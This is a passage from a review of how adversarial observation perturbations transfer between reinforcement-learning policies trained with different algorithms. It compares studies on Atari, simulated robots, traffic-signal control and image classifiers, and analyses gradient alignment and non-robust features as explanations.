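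*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a design closer to the source-by-target matrix. It optimises a separate patch for each of three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, using about 6,000 queries per patch. It tests each patch unchanged on the other two models, in five trials per scenario, and also measures how often each model recommends an unsafe action with no patch present. The paper attributes differences between targets to architecture because the patch stays the same. But the three models also had different training, and one model may be easier to mislead with any patch. Separating these explanations would require several training runs of each architecture on the same data.

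Korkmaz also tested transfer in only one direction, computing perturbations on ordinary policies and applying them to SA-DDQN policies. For image classifiers, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that perturbations transfer better when they are computed on models trained to resist perturbations than on ordinary models. If the same is true of reinforcement learning policies, swapping source and target in Korkmaz's test could change the perturbations' impact considerably, even though the two networks and any weaknesses they share would be the same.

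## What have later experiments found about transfer between algorithms?

Transfer between policies trained with different algorithms can depend heavily on which policy is the source and which is the target. On a simulated one-legged robot, Xiong and colleagues found that 98% of the slightly shifted states in which a PPO policy failed also made an A2C policy fail, but 13% of those in which the A2C policy failed made the PPO policy fail. Later studies also found that weaknesses often carry over from one algorithm's policy to another's. Most of them didn't measure transfer between two policies trained with the same algorithm, so they are less help in checking Huang and colleagues' finding, from DQN, TRPO and A3C, that changing the algorithm weakens transfer.

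### Unsafe states in simulated robots

Xiong and colleagues compared 14 policies for three simulated robots. The one-legged Hopper had policies trained with A2C, PPO and TRPO. The two-legged HalfCheetah had these three plus ACKTR (a variant of A2C with a more elaborate update rule), DDPG and SAC. The four-legged Ant had A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3. DDPG, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (a refined DDPG) learn action values from a replay memory, as DQN does, but also train a separate network to choose continuous actions, so they don't belong clearly to either algorithm family.

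For each policy, the researchers recorded runs in which the robot stayed safe. They took a state from such a run, shifted its positions, angles and velocities by at most ε each, and restarted the robot from there. If the robot later broke a safety rule, they counted the shifted state as unsafe for that policy. Hopper, for example, must keep its body above a set height and not tip too far. The limit ε was 0.001 for Hopper, 0.0075 for Ant and 0.02 for HalfCheetah.

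The search for unsafe states used Bayesian optimisation rather than gradients. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. Each search tried 10 random shifts, then 30 chosen this way. The transferable ratio is the share of one policy's unsafe states that are also unsafe for another.

On Hopper, the A2C policy failed in 98% of PPO's unsafe states and 97% of TRPO's, but the PPO policy failed in only 13% of A2C's unsafe states and 23% of TRPO's. All three are policy-gradient algorithms, so this percentage can be very high or very low within one algorithm family.

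Part of the asymmetry may arise because the A2C policy has more unsafe states than the PPO policy. Suppose that the search had found every unsafe state for both policies in one common pool, and that PPO had 100 of them. A2C would share 98. If those 98 are 13% of A2C's unsafe states, A2C has about 750. The two ratios would then differ because A2C is more fragile, however many unsafe states the policies share. Random shifts give this some support, since they made the A2C policy fail in 1.29% of trials and the PPO policy in 0.41%, but that difference is threefold, not sevenfold.

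Another likely cause is that the shifted states come from the source policy's own runs. The target policy starts partway through a gait it never learned, and it might fail just as often from the unshifted state. The Ant results make this plausible. Each of the other four policies failed in more than 78% of the DDPG policy's unsafe states, including an A2C policy that failed in only 0.17% of random shifts around its own runs. General fragility can't explain the A2C policy's failures, but an unfamiliar gait might. Xiong and colleagues don't report the simple control of starting each target from the source's unshifted states.

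Because the shift moved the robot itself and not just the observation, a policy that fails has failed to recover from its situation rather than misread it. Xiong and colleagues point out that some states may be beyond recovery for any policy, and these would count as transfer to every target. Such states are probably too rare to explain the Ant result, because adding a detector and a backup policy trained to keep the robot safe prevented 94.3% of the DDPG policy's failures.

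On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the SAC policy's unsafe states transferred poorly to all five other policies, even to the one trained with DDPG, a fairly similar algorithm. Transfer was also generally lower on HalfCheetah than on the other two robots. Similarity between algorithms was therefore a poor guide to transfer, since on another robot DDPG's unsafe states transferred well to A2C and PPO, which are less similar to it.

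However, the study used only one ready-made policy for each algorithm and robot, so it can't show how much of this variation comes from the algorithms and how much from individual training runs.

### Perturbations learned from several policies at once

If transfer depends so much on the source, learning a perturbation from several sources might make it more reliable. Pan, Cao and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, a 2020 workshop paper, tried this on HalfCheetah and on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. They trained an attack network f that takes the observation x and outputs a perturbation, so that the target receives

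x + ε · tanh(f(x))

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so no input value changes by more than ε. The perturbation changes the observation, which is a list of joint positions and velocities, without moving the robot. The study therefore tests observation perturbations more directly than that of Xiong and colleagues.

The attack network learned by altering a source policy's observations during play. Its reward was the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and it also learned to lower the policy's estimate of future return. In the version with several sources, which the paper calls domain randomization, the attack network trained against policies from a range of conditions. Pan and colleagues then tested it on a policy from a held-out condition and compared it with an attack network trained on a single source.

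| What varied | Variants | Several sources compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 21 sets of body masses | As good or better |
| Network structure | 2, 3 or 4 layers | As good or better |
| Action space | 4 to 8 dimensions | As good or better |
| Reward function | 5 functions | Sometimes worse |
| Algorithm | DDPG, NAF and SAC | Not always better |

NAF (normalized advantage functions) is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. The researchers also trained PPO policies but left them out of the transfer test between algorithms.

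When the dynamics, network structure or action space changed, the attack network trained on several sources sometimes did more harm than one trained on the target itself. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on varied sources makes the perturbations more reliable as well as more transferable. The result for network structure is also evidence that modest differences in depth don't prevent transfer, although these networks are small and fully connected, unlike the image-processing networks in the Atari studies.

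Transfer was hardest when the reward function differed. The five reward functions for Walker2d each correspond to a different walking speed, from 0 to 10. A policy rewarded for standing still has a different task from one rewarded for running, so a perturbation that ruins one may have little effect on the other. Even so, the method had some success on Walker2d. Because a difference in reward can hinder transfer, a comparison of algorithms has to keep the reward the same. Poor transfer between reward functions doesn't imply poor transfer between algorithms that share one.

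Pan and colleagues designed their test between algorithms better than most. They trained one attack network on each of DDPG, NAF and SAC and tested each network on all three policies, which gives a full source-by-target matrix with the white-box results on the diagonal. They also trained an attack network on all three policies together, and used budgets of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

Transfer was often considerable even from a single source. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.2, the attack network trained on SAC harmed the DDPG policy more than the one trained on DDPG did. Pan and colleagues think SAC may explore more during training, so that an attack network trained against it learns more about an agent's weaknesses. Another possible explanation is that the DDPG attack network was poorly trained. Training several attack networks per source would help distinguish between these explanations.

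Training on all three algorithms didn't always improve the result. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the already strong transfer between algorithms, but elsewhere they describe that transfer as "not very stable". Both can be true if transfer is strong between some pairs of algorithms and weak between others, as Xiong and colleagues found. Adding a second and third algorithm would then help only when the first transferred poorly.

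There are three reasons to be cautious about the strong transfer. DDPG, NAF and SAC all learn action values from replay, so the test doesn't cover transfer to an algorithm that learns from fresh play, such as PPO. The perturbation budgets are also large. In the 2022 study of transfer between seeds, a budget of 0.01 removed most of HalfCheetah's return. A budget of 0.2 is twenty times that, so if the two studies scaled their observations in the same way, differences between sources would be hard to see. Finally, Pan and colleagues don't include a test with random noise.

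The paper's way of comparing conditions also makes transfer ratios hard to calculate. Because returns varied so much between conditions, its supplement gives many of them as a multiple of the return under a white-box PGD perturbation. Suppose a policy normally scores 8,000, PGD reduces its score to 1,000, and a transferred perturbation reduces it to 2,000. The transferred perturbation gets a value of 2 and PGD gets a value of 1, which makes the transferred perturbation look much less effective, although it reduced the score by 86% as much.

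*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found little benefit from using more source algorithms. The researchers trained a perturbation generator on 40,000 recorded trajectories from A2C alone, from A2C and ACER (which uses a replay memory), or from A2C, ACER and ACKTR. In Pong and Qbert, the generator did about as much harm in each case, but took longer to reach a stable level when it learned from several algorithms. All three are actor-critic methods, so they may be too alike for variety to help.

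### From value-based sources to policy-gradient targets

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) tested transfer between the two families. The source policies were always value-based. The targets were policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2 (an implementation of PPO) on CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

For each target, they recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of its play and trained a source by deep Q-learning from demonstrations. This method first trains a Q-network on the recordings, then lets it go on learning from its own play. The loss combines the usual Q-learning errors with a term that favours the demonstrated action a_E:

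max over a of [Q(x, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(x, a_E)

Here l is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for any other. The term is zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 higher than every other action's. The source therefore learns to assign higher values to the target's actions, and it uses action values even when the target is an A2C or PPO2 policy.

Behzadan and Hsu then computed an FGSM perturbation on the source at each step, with a step size of 0.01. If the perturbation changed the source's action, they presented it to the target and counted a successful transfer if the target's action also changed. The table shows the average number of successful transfers per 500-step episode.

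| Target | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 1,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.1 | 78.2 | 3.3 |
| A2C | 156.4 | 151.5 | 21.6 |
| PPO2 | 173.9 | 113.0 | 74.7 |

With 5,000 recorded steps, perturbations from the value-based sources changed the PPO2 policy's action about as often as the DQN policy's, in roughly 35% of steps. If crossing between algorithm families greatly weakened transfer, the DQN policy's action should have changed much more often than the PPO2 policy's. With fewer recorded steps, the DQN policy had the lowest count of the three.

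That reversal isn't good evidence that transfer is stronger between families, because each entry comes from one source policy, and a single badly trained one could account for the 3.3.

The counts also can't be converted into transfer rates, because Behzadan and Hsu tried a perturbation on the target only if it had already changed the source's action, and they don't report how often that happened. The 3.3 entry would mean nearly perfect transfer if the source changed its action four times per episode, but almost no transfer if it did so 300 times. They also report no count for random noise, although it is a strong baseline in CartPole.

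Behzadan and Hsu found higher counts with more recordings, which they attribute to a smaller gap between the source's training data and the target's. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the source with 5,000 recorded steps is partly a copy of its target, and so a poor substitute for an independently trained DQN policy. The similar results for DQN and PPO2 may therefore reflect successful copying more than shared weaknesses.

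The counts also don't show how much harm the perturbations did. An episode of 500 steps is a full-length game here, so either the changed actions never reached the game or they did little damage. In a separate experiment, an adversary used the source's action values to choose when to force the target into its worst action. An average of between 6 and 11 forced actions per episode reduced every target's score by more than 95%. But Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every attempt to force an action would succeed, so this experiment tests the adversary's timing and choice of action, not the transfer of perturbations. Choosing a bad action is also easy in CartPole, because there are only two actions.

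In Atari games, Zhao and colleagues used a source model that had learned to predict a DQN agent's actions, and tested its perturbations on agents trained with A2C and Rainbow. They perturbed one observation to try to change the agent's action several steps later. With perturbations of up to 0.3 per input value, this worked better against A2C than against Rainbow, even though Rainbow is an extension of DQN and A2C is a policy-gradient method.

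Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Rainbow's greater complexity. If they are right, the result depends on how robust each target is and has little to do with the source's algorithm. Repeating the test with a source that had learned from A2C would show whether Rainbow was still the harder target. The budget is also 300 times the 0.001 that was enough to halve many returns in the 2017 experiments. Above 0.7, the perturbations succeeded more than 70% of the time against every agent in both games, which leaves little room for differences between algorithms.

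### A same-algorithm baseline from imitation learning

The comparison missing from these studies has been made for robot policies that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested several such algorithms on three tasks of increasing complexity, Lift, Can and Square. The researchers computed universal perturbations, which stay the same for every observation, and tested them on policies trained with the same algorithm but with different weights, and on policies trained with other algorithms. They compared the results with a random baseline.

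Perturbations from the same algorithm generally did the most harm. Those from a different algorithm did less, but usually still more than random ones, especially on the more complex tasks. Huang and colleagues found the same order in Atari games, and the random baseline here shows that much of the harm between algorithms was due to transfer.

Transfer also depended on the target algorithm. DP and VQ-BeT generally withstood perturbations from other algorithms better than the rest. IBC performed poorly on Can and Square even without perturbations, so a small drop in its performance on those tasks is not a sign of poor transfer.

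It is unclear how far these findings apply to reinforcement learning, where changing the algorithm also changes the data the policy learns from. This difference in data might weaken transfer further.

### Traffic signals and a claim in a survey

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) doesn't compare reinforcement learning algorithms, although its source and targets learned in different ways. Every target was trained with PPO. The source was a small network trained by supervised learning to predict which signal phase the PPO policy would choose at a simulated junction in Cologne.

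The study is more useful as a warning about transfer ratios. The perturbations could only add imaginary vehicles to the reported queues on one approach to the junction. With up to ten extra vehicles per lane, perturbations computed on the source raised the average wait from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds, while random additions raised it to 9.8. In a separate comparison, the average wait was 16.4 seconds with the source's perturbations and 17.0 with perturbations computed from the target's own gradients. With random additions as the noise control, the transfer ratio is about 0.9.

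However, always reporting the largest permitted queue, without using a source network, raised the wait to 17.5 seconds. Perturbations could only increase the reported queue, so the source network had almost no effect on their direction. When Saleh and colleagues removed these restrictions, white-box perturbations raised the wait to 56.4 seconds. A high transfer ratio is good evidence of a shared weakness only when a perturbation computed from the source network could have had the wrong direction.

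They also repeated the attack on five PPO policies trained from different seeds. The waits ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds, all below the 15.4 seconds for the policy in the main experiment. Waits can therefore differ by several seconds even between policies trained with the same algorithm.

Wu and colleagues report a more direct result in their 2025 survey. Perturbations designed for DQN, they write, remained effective against A2C and PPO policies in strategy games. Perturbations designed for A2C also greatly reduced other algorithms' returns, but the attacker had to apply them more often. Wu and colleagues credit this to "Fan et al.", and their reference is to a 2022 conference paper by Fan and Hao, *Precise Key Frames Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (The 2026 study that compared recordings from donor and target policies is by a different group, led by Fan and Jiang.)

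The survey's summary supports the claim that perturbations transfer from DQN to policy-gradient targets, but it is weak evidence of how well they transfer. It includes no returns, budgets or number of training runs, and no comparison with noise. The difference in frequency is also hard to interpret. If perturbations from A2C had to be applied to more frames to do the same harm, each one was probably less effective, but a fair comparison would apply both kinds equally often and at the same moments.

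### The studies side by side

The measures in this table differ too much for the numbers to be ranked against one another.

| Study | Source | Target | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | One ready-made policy per algorithm and robot | Other policies for the same robot | Share of the source's unsafe states that are unsafe for the target | Hopper: PPO to A2C 98%, A2C to PPO 13%. Ant: DDPG to all others above 78% |
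| Pan and colleagues | Attack network trained on DDPG, NAF, SAC or all three | DDPG, NAF and SAC | Return | Often strong but unstable, and more sources did not always help |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | Generator trained on A2C, with or without ACER and ACKTR | Policies for Pong and Qbert | Attack performance | Similar for every choice of source |
| Behzadan and Hsu | Q-network trained on 5,000 recorded steps of the target's play | DQN, A2C and PPO2 | Changed actions per 500 steps | 175, 156 and 174 |
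| Zhao and colleagues | Network that predicts a DQN agent's actions | A2C and Rainbow | Change in a later action | More success against A2C |
| *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* | Policies that learn from demonstrations | Same and other algorithms | Task performance | Most harm within an algorithm, less between algorithms, usually least from random perturbations |
| Saleh and colleagues | Supervised imitator of the target | PPO only | Average wait | 15.4 seconds, against 17.5 with no source at all |
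| Fan and Hao, as summarised by Wu and colleagues | DQN and A2C | Several algorithms, including A2C and PPO | Return | Transfer in both cases, with more frequent perturbations needed from A2C |

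## Why is transfer weaker between algorithm families?

A perturbation computed on one policy harms another to the extent that the two policies' input gradients point the same way. Gradients are probably less aligned between algorithm families because the policies learn from different situations, and perhaps also because they train on different objectives. Published experiments haven't separated these two causes. A target policy is also harmed less if it has wide margins between its actions or is more robust in general. Neither property alone can explain the weaker transfer between algorithms that Huang and colleagues found, because the same target was harmed less when the source policy came from another algorithm.

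### How much of the white-box effect survives

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for transfer between classifiers that applies equally well to policies. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to its input, and h the same gradient for the source. A small perturbation η raises the target's loss by approximately g · η. An attacker who knows only h will choose the η that raises the source's loss most.

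Under an l-infinity limit of ε, that choice is ε · sign(h), and it raises the target's loss by ε times the sum of gᵢ sign(hᵢ). The white-box perturbation, ε · sign(g), raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the white-box effect that survives:

l-infinity share = Σ gᵢ sign(hᵢ) / ‖g‖₁

Under an l2 limit, the source's perturbation points along h and the white-box one along g, so the share is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

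l2 share = g · h / (‖g‖₂ ‖h‖₂)

The budget and the length of h cancel out of both formulas, so a source with tiny gradients is as good as one with large gradients that point the same way.

For example, a target might have four inputs and the gradient (4, −3, 2, −1), whose absolute entries add up to 10. The table compares two possible sources. Its last column is for an l1 perturbation applied entirely to the input with the source's largest gradient entry.

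| Source gradient | l-infinity share | l2 share | l1 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2, 1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 |
| (5, 1, 1, −1) | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1 |

Each source has one wrong sign. In the first, the wrong sign is at the target's smallest entry, so the loss rises by 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 8 out of a possible 10. In the second, it is at the entry of −3, so the loss rises by only 4 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 4. A wrong sign reduces the increase by twice the size of the target's entry, because the perturbation lowers the loss by that amount instead of raising it.

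Because an Atari observation has so many entries, even poor agreement between gradients makes a transferred perturbation much stronger than random noise. Suppose that all 28,224 entries of the target's gradient have the same size and the source matches 55% of their signs. The share is then 0.1, while random signs would typically give about 0.006 (1/168), so the transferred perturbation is about 17 times as strong as noise. A larger budget can also make up for poor alignment. In the linear approximation, a perturbation with a share of 0.2 and a budget of 0.005 raises the loss as much as a white-box one with a budget of 0.001. This could be why perturbations from another seed did nearly full harm at 0.005 but less at smaller budgets.

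These shares measure the target's loss at one observation, whereas transfer ratios depend on the return. The shares also depend on which action the source prefers. Suppose a game has only two actions, and the source prefers up where the target prefers down. The source's perturbation then favours down and strengthens the target's choice, so the share is negative. Experiments on classifiers can avoid this problem by using the correct label. Without a correct label, perturbations may transfer poorly between policies that play differently, even if the policies respond to the same things on the screen.

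### Why l1 perturbations may cross between algorithms so well

In the example, the largest entry in both sources has the same position and sign as the largest entry in the target. An l1 perturbation of that single entry therefore keeps its full effect, however much the other entries differ. If Atari policies respond similarly to a few decisive pixels but differently to thousands of minor ones, l1 perturbations would keep almost all of their effect when transferred between algorithms, while l-infinity perturbations would lose much of theirs.

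This explanation would fit the nearly full l1 transfer that Huang and colleagues observed, but they did not test it. A test would check whether the largest gradient entries have the same positions and signs in policies trained with different algorithms. They would not have to match under the alternative explanation, that l1 perturbations drove every target policy to its lowest score.

The formula doesn't guarantee an advantage for l1 perturbations. A source with the gradient (2, −3, 2, −1) matches all of the target's signs and keeps the full l-infinity effect. But its largest entry is the second, where the target's gradient has magnitude 3 rather than its maximum of 4, so the l1 share is 0.75. Real l1 perturbations also change more than one value. If the budget covers two entries, the target's loss can rise by at most 4 + 3 = 7. The first source in the table has its two largest entries in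 the right positions. The second has three entries tied for second largest, and it keeps between 1/7 and 6/7 of the effect, depending on which of them is changed.

A little visual evidence suggests that the decisive pixels are in similar places for different policies. Inkawhich and colleagues showed the l2 perturbations computed from several networks for one Pong screen. The patterns from a network trained to predict the target's actions and from one trained to predict its rewards looked much like those from a separately trained agent. Such pictures show the positions of large entries more reliably than their signs, and transfer requires both to match.

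### Why separately trained policies agree at all

It is not obvious why two separately trained networks would have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst permitted perturbation of every input. A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training favours any feature that improves accuracy, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features.

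To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a trained network took it for another class. They then labelled the image as that other class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when each original class always received the same wrong label, which made the visible content misleading. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

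Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the mislabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is consistent with transfer depending on learning similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that perturbations can have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and from which a network could not learn to classify.

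Korkmaz applies this account to policies, arguing that weak directions are properties of the game. When one fixed perturbation pushes a policy towards the same action in many states, Korkmaz argues, it probably acts on a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose that action.

Ilyas and colleagues expect two classifiers to learn similar features because both train on samples from the same distribution. This argument applies less directly to policies, because each policy collects its own samples. A pattern that helps predict reward in the situations one policy encounters may be useless in those another encounters. The argument can still explain why perturbations transfer between policies at all, but it also gives a reason to expect less transfer between policies that play differently.

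Inkawhich and colleagues explain transfer by the task instead. They argue that a source needn't have the same outputs or decision boundaries as the target, provided that it has learned a related task and so uses the input in a similar way. They express this as an ideal in which the average size of

∇ₓJ_source − c ∇ₓJ_target

is as small as possible over many observations, where c is a scaling constant. If a positive c makes the difference zero, the two gradients point in exactly the same direction and the whole white-box effect survives.

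Inkawhich and colleagues tested the idea with three kinds of network, none of which had learned to play the game. The imitator predicted the target's action, the assessor predicted the rewards that would follow, and the psychic predicted the next frame. Perturbations from all three harmed both DQN and PPO agents. Imitators did the most harm, and assessors generally needed larger budgets to do as much harm. Psychics were usually weaker than imitators but roughly matched them in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout's predictable physics, since almost everything that changes between frames in that game depends on the agent's move.

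The two accounts are compatible, because related tasks make many of the same features useful, but they imply different things about algorithm families. If the features depend only on the game, the algorithm should make little difference. If they depend on how closely the learned tasks are related, transfer could weaken gradually as the tasks become less similar.

### What predicts transfer between classifiers

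Experiments on classifiers confirm that gradient alignment matters. Demontis and colleagues trained several types of model to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for source and target models. They divided the target's error under a transferred perturbation by its error under a white-box one, and this ratio correlated significantly with the cosine between the source's and target's gradients.

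They also found that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient, which limits how much any perturbation can raise the target's loss. It also depends on how much the source's loss at a given input would vary with the sample of training data. Perturbations transferred better from sources whose loss varied less, and simpler, more strongly regularised models tended to have a more stable loss. This variability may matter more for policies than for classifiers, because each training run collects different data. Policies from an algorithm whose runs vary a lot would then be poor sources, even for targets trained with the same algorithm.

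*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far an image has to move before a model changes its answer. For two neural networks that classify handwritten digits, the average distance to the source network's decision boundary in the direction of the perturbation was 1.64, while the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation of length 5 therefore crosses both easily. When the target network had been trained on perturbed images, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to prevent transfer.

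Such closeness is common but not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of the digit data on which linear and quadratic models were both easy to fool, but perturbations did not transfer between them. Two types of learner can therefore solve the same task and have different weaknesses, which must be possible for transfer to be weaker between algorithm families.

### Different objectives

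DQN learns to predict returns, while A3C, TRPO and PPO adjust action probabilities. If the objective determines which features a network learns, two networks trained on identical data with different objectives should have poorly aligned gradients.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in image networks. They made image sets containing only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier, trained other networks on them, and tested how well a simple classifier could use what those networks had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a supervised network kept 0.645 of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images, while a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, kept only 0.141. With robust features, the two kept 0.880 and 0.861. Perturbations also hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways. Li and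 colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of learning and have little use in others.

The gap between DQN and A3C is probably smaller than these results might suggest. Both learn which actions lead to reward in the same game, whereas a diffusion model learns nothing about classes. An A3C network also usually estimates the value of the current state, as DQN must.

Some evidence from games suggests that the training objective has a limited effect on transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues used assessors that predicted only future rewards, but perturbations made with these assessors still harmed PPO agents. Behzadan and Hsu found that perturbations from value-based sources changed a PPO policy's action about as often as a DQN policy's when the sources had enough recordings of the target. However, on a Seaquest screen, the assessor was less sensitive than the agent to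 the submarine and more sensitive to the objects around it, which could bring rewards. Learning to predict value may therefore make a model sensitive to different parts of the screen.

### Different states during training

A policy's training also determines which situations it learns about. If this is the main reason for weaker transfer, perturbations should transfer better from source policies trained on the target's observations, whatever their objective. Transfer should also be stronger in the parts of a game that were common in both policies' training.

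In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) show that policies trained with different algorithms can visit very different parts of a game. They trained or collected policies from seven algorithms, nearly all with the same convolutional layers, and recorded the states each policy visited. In Seaquest, policies trained with A2C and with ES, an evolutionary method that doesn't use backpropagation, visited similar states because they had learned the same mediocre strategy. Policies trained with Ape-X, a high-performing variant of DQN, visited a separate part of the game.

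Such and colleagues also trained image classifiers to identify which algorithm had produced a given state. In Seaquest, the classifiers most often confused A2C, ES and another evolutionary method with one another, and results were similar across a set of 13 games. Seaquest is one of the four games in which Huang and colleagues measured transfer, so a policy-gradient source there may well have rarely encountered the situations a DQN target reached.

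If the source policy was rarely trained on observations like the target's, its preferred action may be a poor label and its gradient may reflect little of what it learned. A source trained on a wider range of observations would have an advantage, so transfer could be stronger in one direction than the other. DQN's replay memory might provide that wider range.

Several studies are consistent with shared states being important for transfer. Behzadan and Munir's two Q-networks trained on the same stored games and shared more than 70% of their perturbations. Inkawhich and colleagues' imitators, assessors and psychics all learned from the target's play, as did Behzadan and Hsu's sources. In the last two studies, perturbations transferred even though the sources' objectives differed considerably from the target's.

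But most of these sources also learned to copy the target's actions, which would improve transfer by itself. The assessors and psychics are more informative because they didn't predict actions, though the frames and rewards they learned from still resulted from the target's actions. These results make different states a more plausible cause of the weaker transfer between families than different objectives alone, but they don't show how much of the loss is due to different states.

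Comparing transfer on Seaquest could separate the two causes. A2C and Ape-X both train with gradients, and Such and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of gradient-trained policies gave less weight to older frames, while those of evolutionary policies did not. A2C therefore learns more like Ape-X, but on Seaquest the states it visits are closer to those ES visits. If perturbations from A2C transferred better to ES than to Ape-X, the states visited would be the more likely explanation.

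### Action margins and random actions

Even with the same gradient alignment, policies can differ in how easily their actions change. Suppose a white-box perturbation raises another action's score by 10 relative to the preferred action, a perturbation computed on a policy trained with the same algorithm raises it by 6, and one computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm raises it by 4. If the preferred action leads by 3, all three perturbations change the action. If it leads by 5, the cross-algorithm perturbation fails, and if it leads by 8, only the white-box one succeeds. The size of this lead determines whether a moderate difference in alignment produces a large difference in harm or no difference.

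Random choice has a different effect. Because A3C policies sample their actions, a growing perturbation should harm them more gradually, whichever source supplies it.

The target's margins and randomness cannot by themselves make transfer weaker between algorithm families, because they are the same whether the source is another DQN policy or an A3C policy. If all sources were equally well aligned with the target, they would all do equal harm. Margins can only enlarge or hide the effect of differences in alignment.

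The source policy's margins could also reduce transfer through the softmax, which Huang and colleagues applied to DQN's action values at a fixed temperature of 1, without rescaling them. In the earlier Pong example, with action values of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, the stronger of the two rival actions gets about 80% of the weight that the loss gradient gives to the pair. If the values were ten times larger, the actions would be ranked the same, but almost all of that weight would go to the stronger rival, which would change the direction of the perturbation.

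DQN's values are on the scale of the game's rewards, but the scores inside a policy-gradient network have no fixed scale. Some of the drop in transfer between families could therefore come from how experimenters compute the perturbation. They could easily check this by recomputing the DQN perturbations at several temperatures. If transfer to A3C and TRPO improved greatly at some temperature, the policies would share more weaknesses than the original experiment suggests.

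### Targets that are more robust

Transfer between algorithm families may be weaker because the target policy resists all perturbations. If so, perturbations from any source should do it little harm, including white-box perturbations and those from policies trained with the same algorithm.

There is some evidence that algorithm families differ in how robust they are to perturbed observations. When Such and colleagues added increasing noise to observations, methods that represent the policy directly seemed more robust than value-based ones, with some caveats. Huang and colleagues also found that DQN policies were the most fragile under white-box perturbations.

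Huang and colleagues compared sources for the same target algorithm, so greater robustness in some targets is a poor explanation for the ordering they found. It may explain results in studies that compare different targets, such as the difference Zhao and colleagues found between A2C and Rainbow.

Measuring the size of each target's gradient may not reliably correct for robustness across learning algorithms, because the scale of the loss can differ between types of model for reasons unrelated to robustness. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient size between learning algorithms. In their digit experiment, one of the logistic regression models had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

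Robustness may also contribute to asymmetric transfer, such as Xiong and colleagues found between A2C and PPO on the Hopper robot. At a single observation, the l2 share is the same in both directions because the cosine doesn't depend on which gradient comes first. A large asymmetry must therefore come from something else, such as the target's margins or the states used to test it. Under an l-infinity limit, the share can differ by direction. In the earlier example, it is 0.4 from the second source to the target and 0.75 in the reverse direction.

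### A test with image classifiers

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers that had the same architecture and data but were trained differently. One group was trained with ordinary supervised learning, and the other with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, treating each image as a one-step game. In each game, the network sampled a class, received a reward of 1 if it was correct, and raised the probability of rewarded choices. Half of its choices were completely random, to encourage exploration.

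On CIFAR-10, the supervised network classified 90.7% of unperturbed images correctly and the reinforcement-trained network 88.5%. The researchers then used PGD to compute perturbations on each network and tested both networks on each set. The table gives their accuracy on the perturbed images.

| Source | Supervised target | Reinforcement-trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.8% | 8.3% |
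| Reinforcement-trained | 48.5% | 48.8% |

Perturbations from the supervised network transferred almost fully. Those from the reinforcement-trained network seem to have transferred poorly, but they were already weak, and harmed the network that produced them no more than they harmed the supervised one.

The reinforcement-trained network wasn't much more robust than the supervised one. Under a stronger gradient method from the AutoAttack suite, its accuracy fell to 16.7%, against 15.4% for the supervised network. Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, the figures were 12.0% and 11.6%. PGD was less effective at finding the reinforcement-trained network's weaknesses. For the supervised network, successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. For the reinforcement-trained network, the cosine was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the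 last.

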